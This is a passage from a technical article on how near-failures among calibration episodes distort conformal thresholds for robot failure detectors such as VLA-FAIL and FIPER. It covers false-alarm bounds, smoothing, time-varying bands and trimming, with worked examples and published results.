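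Larger calibration sets solve the problem only if ε is below α. At ε = 2%, 200 episodes contain four near-failures on average, fewer than the ten episodes that make up the top 5%. At ε = 20%, they contain 40, and the highest-scoring 5% of labeled successes would all be near-failures however large the calibration set. The threshold would be the 75th percentile of the near-failure scores, so three quarters of near-failures would pass without an alarm, along with any failures that scored no higher. The near-failure rates measured on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks were mostly well above 5%.

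These are worst cases, since near-failures rarely outscore every clean success. At the other extreme, near-failures score exactly like clean successes. The threshold is then a near-failure's score with probability ε, but on average it is the same as it would be if every episode were a clean success. Most detectors will fall between these extremes. A developer needs to know how many of the top few calibration scores belong to near-failures, and can find out quickly by watching the videos of those episodes.

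### Brief spikes and smoothing

Because calibration uses each episode's maximum score, a brief spike counts as much as a long one of the same height. If 19 episodes each last 200 steps, the calibration set contains 3,800 scores, but at α = 0.05 a single one of them sets the threshold, regardless of the other 199 scores in its episode.

The feature-distance score in VLA-FAIL is especially vulnerable to this. The policy produces a separate set of features for each action in its plan, and the score at each step is the largest distance among them. For π0.5, which plans 20 actions at a time, one unusual set of features at one step of one episode can determine the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues take the maximum so that a single unlikely feature can raise an alarm, and they found that the score needed no smoothing.

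The action-consistency score is smoothed because a policy sometimes changes its plan during a successful episode. Each new value is 90% of the previous smoothed value plus 10% of the current raw score, so a spike that lasts one planning step keeps only a tenth of its height. After k steps at a new, constant raw score, the smoothed score has covered 1 − 0.9^k of the rise, which is 41% after 5 steps, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. The robot usually carries out ten actions between plans, so a policy has to hesitate for a long time before the smoothed score fully reflects the hesitation.

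FIPER adds up the scores within a sliding window. Suppose the ordinary score is 1 and an object slips for one step, raising the score to 10. The episode's maximum is then ten times the ordinary level without a window, but with a window of 15 steps the sum rises from 15 to 24, or 1.6 times the ordinary level. If the score stays at 10 for 15 steps or more, the sum still reaches ten times the ordinary level. Smoothing therefore reduces how much a brief slip with a quick recovery affects the threshold, but does little about a bystander object that stays out of place.

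Römer and colleagues found that a window greatly reduced false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. They also argue that it makes the detector more robust to outliers in the calibration episodes. The best window length varied widely. The action-entropy score on its own worked best with a window of 45 steps, and the score for unfamiliar observations with no window at all. If developers choose the window by overall performance, the score for unfamiliar observations therefore gets no window and keeps its brief spikes.

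Some detectors add up the score over the whole episode, so a single spike matters even less. But the total grows with the length of the episode. Römer and colleagues observed that this approach recognized failures mainly because they lasted longer than successes. A robot that succeeds on its fifth attempt also takes longer, so its episode may have the highest total in the calibration set and determine the threshold, even though none of its individual scores was unusually high.

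### One recovery in a time-varying band

FAIL-Detect and one version of FIPER use a threshold that varies over the episode. This makes sense when some phases of a task, such as grasping, normally score higher than others. Both detectors follow a method by Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini that treats an episode's scores as a curve over time.

1. Divide the successful calibration episodes into two groups, here called the shape group and the height group.
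2. At each step t, average the scores of the shape group to get the mean curve μ(t).
3. Choose a width function w(t). It can be constant, or it can be the largest distance from the mean curve at step t among the curves in the shape group, leaving out the most extreme curves.
4. For each episode in the height group, find its largest deviation from the mean curve over all steps, measured in units of w(t).
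5. Set k at the conformal rank of these deviations, just as a constant threshold is set at a rank of the maxima.
6. Use μ(t) + k·w(t) as the threshold at step t.

The effect of a recovery depends on whether its episode is in the shape group or the height group. Suppose clean scores in the shape group lie between 8 and 12 at every step and average 10, so the width is 2. The height group has 19 episodes, α is 0.05, and the largest clean deviation is 1.5 widths. The threshold is then 10 + 1.5 × 2 = 13 at every step. Now suppose an object slips at step 60 of one episode, and the score jumps to 30 at that step before the robot recovers.

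| Where the recovery lands | Threshold at step 60 | Threshold at other steps |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (clean data) | 13 | 13 |
| shape group of 40, width function leaves it out | 14.3 | 13 |
| shape group of 10, width function includes it | 39 | 13 |
| height group of 19 | 30 | 30 |

The recovery does little damage in a shape group of 40. It raises the mean at step 60 by only 0.5, and the width function leaves out its curve because the curve is among the most extreme 5%. With fewer than 19 curves, the rule in FAIL-Detect leaves none out at α = 0.05. In a group of ten, the recovery's curve therefore stays in, and at step 60 the mean rises to 12, the width to 18 and the threshold to 39. A failure at that moment would probably go unnoticed, but the detector would work normally during the rest of the episode.

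The height group has no such protection. The recovery deviates by 20 points, or ten widths, so k becomes 10 instead of 1.5. Since k multiplies the width at every step, a slip at step 60 also raises the threshold at step 150. A later failure that scored 25 would have triggered an alarm if the data were clean, but now it does not.

The band can even do worse than a constant threshold. Suppose the width is 1 at step 60, because successful episodes are usually calm at that point, and 4 during a busier phase. The same slip is then a deviation of 20 widths, which raises the threshold in the busy phase to 10 + 20 × 4 = 90, three times the highest score in the calibration set. A finite constant threshold set by rank can never exceed that highest score.

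Timing causes a separate problem. Römer and colleagues point out that if a robot needs a second attempt to grasp an object, everything that follows happens later than usual. The band then compares scores from one phase of the task with the normal scores of another. The episode can therefore deviate strongly from the mean curve without ever reaching an unusually high score, so it can raise k even when it would not have raised a constant threshold.

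Long episodes also affect the end of the band. If recording stops when the task is done, only the slowest successes have scores at late steps, and many of these may be retries. Near-failures would then define what is normal at those steps. Seligmann and colleagues avoided time-varying thresholds because episode lengths varied too much, particularly in a task where the robot put one to three cubes into a drawer.

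FIPER's best results came from a simpler time-varying threshold, which is the mean score at each step plus a multiple of that step's standard deviation. A recovery then raises the threshold only at the steps where it happened. With 25 episodes, an ordinary standard deviation of 1 and a multiple of 1.645, the slip in the example would raise the threshold at step 60 from 11.6 to 16.8. However, this threshold lacks the conformal guarantee, because every step adds another chance of a false alarm.

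Römer and colleagues compared all three options for the full FIPER detector. The step-by-step threshold detected 91% of failures but raised alarms on 35% of labeled successes. The band detected 72% with alarms on 16%, and the constant threshold detected 59% with alarms on 13%. These differences may not be due to near-failures, since a threshold set separately for each step is usually lower even with clean data.

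### A score that ranks well and a threshold that detects almost nothing

The VLA-FAIL results show that the quality of a score and the quality of its threshold can differ widely. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated the threshold for each real-robot task on 20 successful episodes with α = 0.05, so the rank formula sets it at the highest score reached in any of those episodes.

In the Blocks task, the robot had to stack one small wooden block on another. The researchers used the precision-recall curve to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that fall on episodes that fail. The curve shows both at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a score that ranks all failures above all successes, and roughly equal to the share of episodes that fail for a random score.

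With the policy π0.5, which failed in 44% of Blocks episodes, the feature-distance score had an area under the curve of 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect. At the calibrated threshold, the detector raised no false alarms, but its recall was 0.03. The published rates imply that it caught one of about 33 failures. Other combinations showed similar gaps between area under the curve and recall.

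| Task and policy | Score | Area under the curve | Area for a random score | Recall at the calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | feature distance | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | action consistency | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Blocks, X-VLA | feature distance | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Stack T, π0.5 | action consistency | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Mixer, π0.5 | action consistency | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

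X-VLA is a smaller policy. In Stack T the robot stands one T-shaped object on another, and in Mixer it puts a cup into a toy kitchen mixer. The last two rows show that smoothing doesn't guarantee a good threshold, because the action-consistency score is the smoothed one.

Seligmann and colleagues blame outliers in the calibration set, writing that with so few episodes and such a low α, a single outlier can raise the threshold considerably. They don't show that the outliers were near-failures. They could have been, since the policies could retry a step that had gone wrong and the episode could still count as a success. But the researchers drew the calibration episodes at random from all successes, including those with altered starting conditions. In Blocks, these conditions included blocks of a different color and a third block on the table. A clean success with oddly colored blocks could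 also lie far from the training data and get a high feature-distance score. Watching videos of the highest-scoring calibration episodes could reveal whether they were near-failures.

A small calibration set does not fully explain the low recall either. Tests on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks, used 100 calibration episodes for each group of tasks. The threshold was the fifth-largest calibration score, so a single outlier could not have determined it. The feature-distance score still had a recall of only 0.20 to 0.44 with π0.5, while it caught every failure with X-VLA. Either at least five of the 100 successful calibration episodes scored very high with π0.5, or the score did not separate that policy's failures from its successes well enough. A contamination rate above 5% would fit the first explanation, but the recall figures alone are not enough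 to tell which is correct.

Calibrating at the 0.9 quantile instead of the 0.95 quantile makes a detector less dependent on one episode. With 20 successes and α = 0.10, the threshold is the second-largest score, so one extreme outlier can raise it only to the highest score among the other 19. At a contamination rate of 5%, the chance that the calibration set contains enough near-failures to determine the threshold falls from 64% to 26%. At a rate of 20%, it falls only from 99% to 93%. However, the detector may also raise alarms on twice as many labeled successes.

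Römer and colleagues varied the quantile from 0.90 to 0.99. Higher values reduced both detections and false alarms, leaving overall accuracy about the same, so they concluded that no quantile was best. Their simulated tasks had 50 calibration successes. With that many, the rank formula means it takes five near-failures to set the threshold at α = 0.10 but only one at α = 0.02. The lower α is therefore riskier when developers suspect near-failures among the calibration successes, even if average accuracy is about the same.

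The effect of an inflated threshold also depends on how the detector combines its scores. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. On Blocks with π0.5, the combined detector therefore kept the action-consistency score's recall of 0.82, though it raised alarms on about 14% of successes. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so one inflated threshold is enough to block detection. If VLA-FAIL had also required both, its recall on Blocks could not have exceeded 0.03.

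## How far the false-alarm guarantee degrades

The false-alarm guarantee only limits alarms on successes, so VLA-FAIL's very low recall on the Blocks task did not violate it. A near-failure that raises the threshold makes alarms rarer on every kind of episode. But near-failures can also score low, which raises the false-alarm rate on clean successes. How far that rate can rise or fall depends on the contamination rate ε and on which successes score high.

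### Two guarantees from one threshold

Suppose a developer calibrates on 100 labeled successes at α = 0.05, and 20% of the policy's successes are near-failures. The developer may care about two different false-alarm rates.

The first is the rate on a new labeled success, which may be clean or a near-failure. The proof by ranks requires only that the new episode and the calibration episodes are exchangeable, and they are, because all of them come from the same mixture of clean successes and near-failures. The guarantee therefore holds in full: the probability of an alarm is at most 5% for any ε and any pattern of scores.

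The second is the false-alarm rate on a new clean success. The calibration episodes mix clean successes with near-failures, so a new clean success is not exchangeable with them and the proof no longer applies. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for conformal prediction in general. The standard guarantee covers new cases from the contaminated mixture, but a guarantee for clean cases requires a separate derivation.

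The first rate matters for an alarm meant to predict task failure, and the second for an alarm meant to warn of danger.

### One inequality and two bounds

Let a₀ be the probability of an alarm on a new clean success and a₁ the probability of an alarm on a new near-failure, both averaged over random draws of the calibration set. A new labeled success is clean with probability 1−ε and a near-failure with probability ε. The first guarantee therefore becomes

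(1−ε)a₀ + εa₁ ≤ α.

Neither term can be negative, so each must be at most α by itself. This gives two bounds:

a₀ ≤ α/(1−ε) and a₁ ≤ α/ε.

At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the first bound is 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, so contamination raises the false-alarm rate on clean successes from 5% to at most 6.25%.

The second bound is much more restrictive when near-failures are common. It generalizes the 11% limit calculated earlier for the RoboCasa-365 average. At ε = 0.2, at most 25% of near-failures can raise an alarm, and across the 38–56% range in the simulated kitchens, the limit falls from 13% to 9%. These percentages are calculated from the bound, not measured.

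The alarm rate can reach its bound in one group, 6.25% for clean successes or 25% for near-failures, only if the other group raises no alarms. Neither bound limits how many true failures the detector misses, because the inequality doesn't include failed episodes.

The results above are averages over calibration sets. The same relation holds for a single set, with that set's own false-alarm rate in place of α. With 19 calibration episodes, one set in twenty gives a rate above 14.6% on labeled successes. At ε = 0.2, the clean rate could then exceed 0.146/0.8, or about 18%. Contamination accounts for less than four points of the excess over α, and the rest comes from the small calibration set.

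### How the bounds compare with published ones

Statisticians usually study this problem under the Huber contamination model, in which each calibration case has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of the clean one. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) obtained the bound α/(1−ε) for a clean new case in this model, which is the same as the first bound above.

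Clarkson and colleagues derived a more detailed version. They worked with coverage, the probability that a clean case falls below the threshold. In terms of alarm rates, their bound is

a₀ ≤ α + ε(a₀ − a₁).

This is the mixture inequality, rearranged to show the direction of the effect. If near-failures raise alarms more often than clean successes do, the last term is negative and the clean rate stays below α. If they raise alarms less often, the clean rate can exceed α.

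The difficulty is that a₀ and a₁ are unknown. Clarkson and colleagues therefore also give a bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions:

a₀ ≤ α + εD.

When the groups barely overlap, D is close to 1, and at α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 the bound is about 25%, four times the 6.25% from simple division. The bound that uses D is tighter only when D is below 0.0625, meaning that near-failures and clean successes have almost the same scores.

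Clarkson and colleagues also bound the clean rate from below, which shows how conservative the detector can become. Without ties, a₀ is at least α − 1/(n+1) − ε(a₁ − a₀). If every near-failure raises an alarm, the lower bound for a large calibration set is (α−ε)/(1−ε). At ε = 0.02 this is 3.1%, so the clean rate lies between 3.1% and 5.1%. Once ε reaches α, the lower bound is zero, and the detector may never raise an alarm on a clean success.

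### A small change in the rate can be a large change in the threshold

Detection can suffer even when the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 5%. Detection depends on where the threshold lies on the score scale, and the threshold can move a long way while the false-alarm rate changes by a few points.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, worked out the lowest and highest positions a threshold can take among the clean scores when ε is below α. They studied the length of prediction intervals in regression, but the threshold comes from the same kind of rank. They also showed that the threshold can shift further where clean scores are sparse, because it has to move further to pass the same share of them. A failure detector's threshold usually lies in such a region, because few successes score that high.

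Suppose, for example, that clean scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the calibration set is very large, α is 0.05 and ε is 0.04. With clean data, the threshold would be 1.64. Contamination can move it as low as 1.62, if all near-failures score low, or as high as 2.31, if they all score high. In the second case, the false-alarm rate on clean successes drops from 5% to about 1%.

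Now suppose the scores of real failures follow the same bell curve, but with a mean of 2. A threshold of 1.64 detects about 64% of them, while a threshold of 2.31 detects about 38%. A developer who tested only on successes would see fewer false alarms than expected and might take this as good news.

### Counting places among the highest scores

The mixture inequality describes the average false-alarm rate when the number of near-failures in the calibration set is random. Bashari and colleagues also proved a result for a fixed number, which is useful because it relates the false-alarm rate to a number that a developer could count.

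Let the calibration set contain n₀ clean successes and n₁ near-failures, so that n = n₀ + n₁. Their Lemma 2.2 concerns outliers in general. Applied to near-failures, it bounds the probability of an alarm on a new clean success by

a₀ ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀+1)] × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q)]).

Here Q is the threshold, and F̂₁(Q) is the share of the calibration set's near-failures that score at or below it. E is the average over repeated draws of the scores, with n₀ and n₁ held fixed. The factor n₁/(n₀+1) is roughly the ratio of near-failures to clean successes. If near-failures scored like everything else, about 1−α of them would score at or below the threshold. When fewer do, the expression in parentheses is positive and the bound falls below α.

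The proof again comes down to counting ranks.

1. Put the new clean success together with the n calibration episodes. If there are no ties, it raises an alarm exactly when it is among the j highest of the n+1 scores, where j = ⌊α(n+1)⌋.
2. Each near-failure among those j highest scores takes up one place. The remaining places belong to clean successes.
3. The new clean success is exchangeable with the n₀ clean ones in the calibration set, so each of these n₀+1 episodes is equally likely to hold one of the remaining places.

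The false-alarm rate on clean successes is therefore

a₀ = (j − average number of near-failures among the j highest) / (n₀+1).

Lemma 2.2 follows by replacing j with α(n+1), which is at least j, and by counting only the near-failures that score strictly above the threshold.

Take a calibration set of 95 clean successes and 5 near-failures that outscore all of them, with α = 0.05. The threshold is the fifth-largest of 100 scores, which is the lowest near-failure score. One of the five near-failures lies at the threshold and the other four lie above it, so F̂₁(Q) is 1/5. The bound is

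0.05 − (5/96) × (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.011.

The detector raises alarms on at most about 1.1% of clean successes, although the developer asked for 5%. The actual rate is even lower, and it is zero if near-failures always outscore clean successes, because a new clean success can then never exceed the threshold. The lemma gives a slightly higher number because it doesn't count the near-failure exactly at the threshold.

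The worst case is a calibration set in which no near-failure scores above the threshold. F̂₁(Q) is then 1, and the bound becomes

α(n+1)/(n₀+1).

For 95 clean successes and 5 near-failures, this is 0.05 × 101/96, or 5.3%. For 80 and 20, it is 6.2%, close to the 6.25% from α/(1−ε). The effect in this direction is small because low-scoring near-failures only increase the number of episodes n, and with it the number of places j, without taking up any of those places.

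Most calibration sets will fall between these extremes. The table gives the bound for 80 clean successes and 20 near-failures at α = 0.05. The threshold is the fifth-largest score, so at most four near-failures can lie above it.

| Near-failures above the threshold, on average | Share of the 20 near-failures | Bound on the false-alarm rate for clean successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
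| 2 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.3% |

If, on average, more than a share α of the near-failures score above the threshold, the clean false-alarm rate stays below α. At α = 5%, that share is one near-failure in twenty. Bashari and colleagues' result requires this condition, which is fairly mild because near-failures don't have to score higher than clean successes on average. For example, a set of 20 near-failures might contain 18 smooth but unsafe successes with very low scores and two recovered slips with very high ones. Those two slips would be enough to lower the bound to 3.8%.

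When the number of near-failures is random, Bashari and colleagues adapt a theorem from *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) and obtain the same rearranged inequality as Clarkson and colleagues. Whether the number is fixed or random makes little difference to the conclusion, although a random number adds some variation between calibration sets.

### When contamination makes false alarms more frequent

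The clean false-alarm rate can rise above α only if near-failures raise alarms less often than clean successes. Bashari and colleagues consider this uncommon in practice. They expect contamination to make a detector conservative if the score is reasonably accurate and the outliers are not adversarial (designed to score low).

That expectation is less reliable for robots, because a score that separates failures from successes accurately may still be low for near-failures. Their unsafe behavior can be familiar to the detector or invisible to its camera. If most near-failures are smooth but unsafe successes of this kind, clean successes get most of the high scores and alarms.

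Clarkson and colleagues illustrated both directions with a regression problem in which 20% of the cases had a different noise level from the clean cases, whose noise had a standard deviation of 1. They used the absolute prediction error as the score and targeted 90% coverage (α = 0.10). They trained and calibrated on simulated data, tested only on clean cases, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each noise level. Coverage rose above 90% when the contaminating noise was larger than the clean noise and fell below it when the contaminating noise was smaller.

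The mixture inequality gives the size of both effects for a large sample. If the contaminating cases have almost no noise, they never exceed the threshold, and the error rate on clean cases rises from 10% to 0.10/0.8, or 12.5%. If their noise has a standard deviation of 3, the error rate on clean cases falls to about 1.8%. The threshold then flags about 43% of the noisier cases, compared with 58% with clean calibration data.

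From such results, Clarkson and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers but no comparable guarantee for small ones. That is true at the original level α, but a guarantee still holds at the weaker level α/(1−ε), which is only slightly higher than α for a contamination rate ε of 5% or even 20%.

At the rates in the simulated kitchens, the false-alarm rate on clean successes can rise well above the 5% target. If 46% of successes are unsafe and none of them raises an alarm, it can reach 9.3%, nearly twice the target. If 56% are unsafe, it can reach 11.4%. Raising no alarm on unsafe successes would be the worst outcome for an alarm meant to catch danger, since every alarm on a success would then be false. The 5% bound would still hold for labeled successes as a whole, so a test that didn't separate clean successes from near-failures would not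 detect the problem.

### False-alarm rates measured on contaminated data

Bashari and colleagues tested their prediction on nine datasets. Three were tables of data from space shuttle sensors, credit card payments and network connections. The other six used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, as the normal cases and took the outliers from six other image collections, including handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

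For each image dataset, they built a calibration set of 3,000 images with a known share of outliers and calculated conformal p-values without cleaning the set. They measured the false-alarm rate on 950 new normal images and the detection rate on 50 new outliers, and averaged both rates over 100 random data splits. The false-alarm rates, averaged over the six image datasets, were as follows.

| Target false-alarm rate α | 1% outliers in calibration | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
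|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The false-alarm rate was below the target in every case and fell as the share of outliers grew. The tabular datasets showed the same pattern. Calibrating on only the normal images, which requires knowing the labels, kept the rate close to the target.

Detection suffered more. At a target of 1%, a detector calibrated on clean images detected 1.17 times as many outliers as one calibrated on a set with 1% outliers. The ratio rose to 1.55 with 3% outliers and 1.96 with 5%. Both detectors used the same score, built from equally contaminated data, so the difference is due to the calibration set alone.

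The loss in detection was greatest where the outliers were easiest to recognize. With 5% outliers and a target of 1%, the detector caught 13.1% of the handwritten digits when calibrated on the uncleaned set and 33.5% when calibrated on the clean one. For outliers from CIFAR-100, which resemble the normal photographs much more closely, the rates were 10.4% and about 16.5%, respectively. Outliers that are easier to recognize take up more of the highest scores in the calibration set, so they raise the threshold further.

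These numbers fit the mixture inequality, with both weighted sums close to the 1% limit. For handwritten digits, the false-alarm rate was 0.3%, so the sum is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 13.1%, or about 0.94%. For CIFAR-100, it is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.4%, or about 1.0%. On the digits, the detector flagged 33.5% of outliers with a clean calibration set. It could not match that with the contaminated set because, with a 1% target and 5% outliers, the bound α/ε limits the share of outliers that can raise an alarm to 20%.

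None of the nine datasets comes from a robot. Contamination was at most 5% in the image tests, far below the near-failure rates in the simulated kitchens, and the calibration sets were at least 25 times as large as those of most robot detectors. The outliers also came from a clearly different population, such as digits among photographs, whereas a near-failure may differ from a clean success for only half a second. The arithmetic still applies to robots, but contamination makes a robot detector conservative only if near-failures account for a large enough share of the high scores.

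### If the share of near-failures changes

The analysis so far assumes that near-failures are as common after deployment as during calibration. This assumption may not hold when the robot moves to a more crowded table or a developer retrains the policy.

Suppose 5% of the successes used for calibration are near-failures, and the detector raises alarms on 2% of clean successes and 62% of near-failures. The false-alarm rate on labeled successes is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%, as intended. If the robot moves to a cluttered kitchen where 20% of its successes are near-failures, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 62% = 14%.

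The guarantee for labeled successes, which contamination had left intact, is now badly broken, while the false-alarm rate on clean successes is still 2%. The increase is a problem if the alarm is meant to predict task failure, because the robot now stops during many recoveries. If the alarm is meant to catch danger, the extra alarms are appropriate because the kitchen is more dangerous.

The clean successes may change as well, for example when a camera shifts or a gripper wears out. Barber and colleagues give a general bound for such cases in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the episodes are independent and each calibration episode's distribution is at distance d from that of the new episode, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most 2d − d². At d = 0.02, this bound is just under four percentage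 points.

The bound covers any kind of change, so it is often loose. When the contamination rate rises by 15 points, d can be as large as 0.15, and the bound allows the false-alarm rate to rise by almost 28 points. The direct calculation gives a rise of 9 points in the example above and could never give more than 15. Barber and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by comparing the distributions of scores instead of whole episodes, so a new tablecloth that doesn't affect the detector's score doesn't count as a change.

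### If near-failures come in batches

Near-failures may also cluster in time. A badly seated gripper can cause slips for a whole afternoon, so a developer who records all the calibration episodes in one session will capture either many near-failures or none.

Suppose that in one session out of twenty, every success is a near-failure, and these near-failures score higher than all clean successes. In all other sessions, every success is clean. Over many sessions, ε is 5%. The developer records 19 calibration episodes in one session at α = 0.05, then uses the detector in other sessions.

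In 95% of cases, the calibration session is normal. The detector then raises alarms on 5% of new clean successes and on every near-failure, which together make up 9.75% of labeled successes. In the remaining 5% of cases, the calibration set contains only near-failures, and alarms on new successes are very rare. On average, the false-alarm rate on labeled successes is about 9.3%, almost twice the target. The rate on clean successes stays just below 5%.

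If the near-failures score lower than all clean successes, the false-alarm rate on clean successes exceeds its bound instead. A calibration session full of near-failures would set the threshold so low that every later clean success raised an alarm. The average false-alarm rate on clean successes would then be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%, or 9.75%, above the α/(1−ε) bound of 5.3%.

Both bounds fail here because episodes from the same session resemble each other more than they resemble the new episode. The simplest precaution is to spread the calibration episodes over as many sessions, starting states and operators as later use will involve, since nineteen episodes from different sessions are much more informative than nineteen from one afternoon.

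### If near-failure is a matter of degree

The formulas divide successes into two groups, but the underlying quantities are continuous. Contact forces of 199 and 201 newtons are practically the same, though only the second counts as unsafe under SafeVLA-Bench's default limit.

This changes ε and therefore both bounds. It does not affect the threshold, because calibration never uses the distinction, or the mixture inequality, which holds for any division of the labeled successes that the developer fixes before looking at the scores. The next table applies the bounds at α = 0.05 to the shares of unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues found under different safety limits.

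| Benchmark and safety limits | Unsafe share of successes ε | Highest possible alarm rate on clean successes | Highest possible alarm rate on near-failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all limits relaxed | 2.4% | 5.1% | 100% |
| LIBERO, default | 19.6% | 6.2% | 26% |
| LIBERO, force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 8.0% | 13% |
| RoboCasa-365, all limits relaxed | 19.0% | 6.2% | 26% |
| RoboCasa-365, default | 45.9% | 9.2% | 11% |
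| RoboCasa-365, force limit lowered to 100 N | 71.1% | 17% | 7% |

Within each benchmark, all three rows could describe the same detector with the same threshold. So a statement such as "at most 6.2% of clean successes raise an alarm" means little unless the developer also states the safety limits.

The rows also show how the bound varies with severity. If a share s of labeled successes is at least as severe as a chosen level, at most a fraction α/s of those successes can raise an alarm. The bound is strict for mild near-failures, which are common, and looser for severe ones, which are rarer. If the score rises with severity, the few alarms that calibration permits will go to the worst episodes. On LIBERO, every success that breaks even the relaxed limits could raise an alarm, with room left for others. In the kitchens, about three quarters of these successes would pass without an alarm even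 with a perfect score.

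## Removing suspicious episodes automatically

Deleting the highest-scoring episodes before computing the threshold removes near-failures if they have the highest scores in the calibration set. This takes one line of code and no labels, but it also deletes clean successes with high scores, which makes false alarms more frequent. Removing episodes by a second signal, such as contact force, can avoid this if the signal is only weakly related to the detector's score among clean successes.

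### Deleting the highest scores

Suppose a developer deletes the share r of episodes with the highest scores and then calibrates as usual. In a large calibration set, the threshold lies above a share 1−α of the remaining episodes, which are themselves the lowest 1−r of all episodes. A share (1−α)(1−r) of all labeled successes therefore scores below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on labeled successes is

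1 − (1−α)(1−r).

At α = 0.05 and r = 0.1, this alarm rate is 14.5%, almost three times the target. If all the successful episodes are clean, all these alarms are false in both senses.

Deleting episodes by their detector score has the same effect as choosing a larger α. If a developer deletes the 10 highest of 100 scores, the threshold is the 4th-largest of the remaining 90, which was the 14th-largest of the original 100. The score of a new episode labeled a success exceeds this threshold with probability 14/101, or 13.9%. Calibrating on all 100 episodes with α = 0.14 would have given the same threshold.

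Robot calibration sets are often so small that deleting one episode matters. With 20 episodes and α = 0.05, deleting the highest score doubles the false-alarm rate from 1/21 (4.8%) to 2/21 (9.5%). With 19 episodes, deleting one leaves 18, which is too few for any finite threshold at the same α.

When the set does contain near-failures, the formula still gives the alarm rate on labeled successes as a whole, but the alarms may fall on different episodes. If near-failures outscore every clean success and r equals the contamination rate ε, every near-failure raises an alarm and the rate on clean successes is exactly α. This case makes the method look reasonable, but it requires a score that separates the two groups perfectly and a correct guess of ε. If the separation is perfect but r is set to 10% when ε is 5%, the false-alarm rate on clean successes rises to 10%.

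### Naive-Trim on data with known contamination

Bashari and colleagues tested this method, which they call Naive-Trim, as a baseline for one in which a person checks the suspicious cases first. They set r to the true share of outliers in the calibration set, an advantage no developer would have. The false-alarm rates on normal images, averaged over the same six image datasets as before, were as follows.

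| Target false-alarm rate α | 1% outliers in calibration | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Trimming moves all of these rates from below their targets to above them, and the excess is worst where the target is low and contamination is high.

At a target of 1% and with 5% outliers, Naive-Trim detected 4.16 times as many outliers as calibration on the uncleaned set, while calibration on a perfectly clean set detected only 1.96 times as many. A crude cleaning method can't beat perfect cleaning by removing outliers, so the rest of Naive-Trim's gain has to come from its higher false-alarm rate.

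A fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. This is possible for the dataset whose outliers are photographs of textures, because Bashari and colleagues' results for it can be converted to absolute detection rates. With 1% outliers, Naive-Trim at a target of 1% detected 33.4% of outliers and the uncleaned set at a target of 2% detected 33.7%, both with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. With 3% outliers, Naive-Trim at a target of 1% detected 42.4% with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, and the clean set at a target of 3% detected 43.7% with a rate of 3.0%.

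The results agree so closely because all these detectors use the same score. Each threshold on that score gives one combination of false alarms and detections. Trimming by the score can't improve how well the score ranks outliers above normal cases, so trimming can only move the detector from one combination to another.

At α = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the formula gives an alarm rate of 5.95% on the contaminated mixture. On the texture dataset, Naive-Trim raised alarms on 3.7% of normal images and 49.3% of outliers. With 5% outliers in the mixture, that is an overall rate of about 6.0% (0.95 × 3.7% + 0.05 × 49.3%). If the score had separated the outliers perfectly, they could have accounted for most of these alarms. Only about half of the outliers triggered an alarm, and the remaining alarms were on normal images.

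### Removing episodes by a second signal

A second signal can add information that the detector's score lacks. Each episode has a maximum detector score A and a second signal S, where a higher S is more suspicious. The developer fixes a cutoff t*, keeps the episodes with S ≤ t*, and computes the threshold from their A scores. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) analyzes this kind of trimming for conformal prediction in general.

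The retained distribution is the distribution of a labeled success given that S ≤ t*. It usually differs from both the original mixture and the distribution of clean successes. If the episodes are independent and the cutoff was fixed in advance, the kept episodes are independent draws from the retained distribution. The earlier proof by ranks then shows that a new labeled success that would itself have passed the filter raises an alarm with probability at most α. Any claim about clean successes in general needs a further argument.

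Let p_c be the probability that the filter keeps a clean success and p_d the probability that it keeps a near-failure. The contamination rate among the kept episodes is

ε̃ = εp_d / [(1−ε)p_c + εp_d].

Suppose 20% of successful episodes are near-failures (ε = 0.2), and the filter keeps 90% of clean successes and 10% of near-failures. Out of 100 successes, it keeps 72 of the 80 clean ones and 2 of the 20 near-failures. The contamination rate among the retained episodes is 2/74, or about 2.7%.

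Contamination is then below α = 0.05, so the 25% limit on the share of near-failures that can raise an alarm disappears.

### Two costs of removal

Wang's bound on the false-alarm rate for clean successes, a₀, has two terms besides α. Restated in terms of alarms, it is

a₀ ≤ α + (1−ε̃)Δ + ε̃D.

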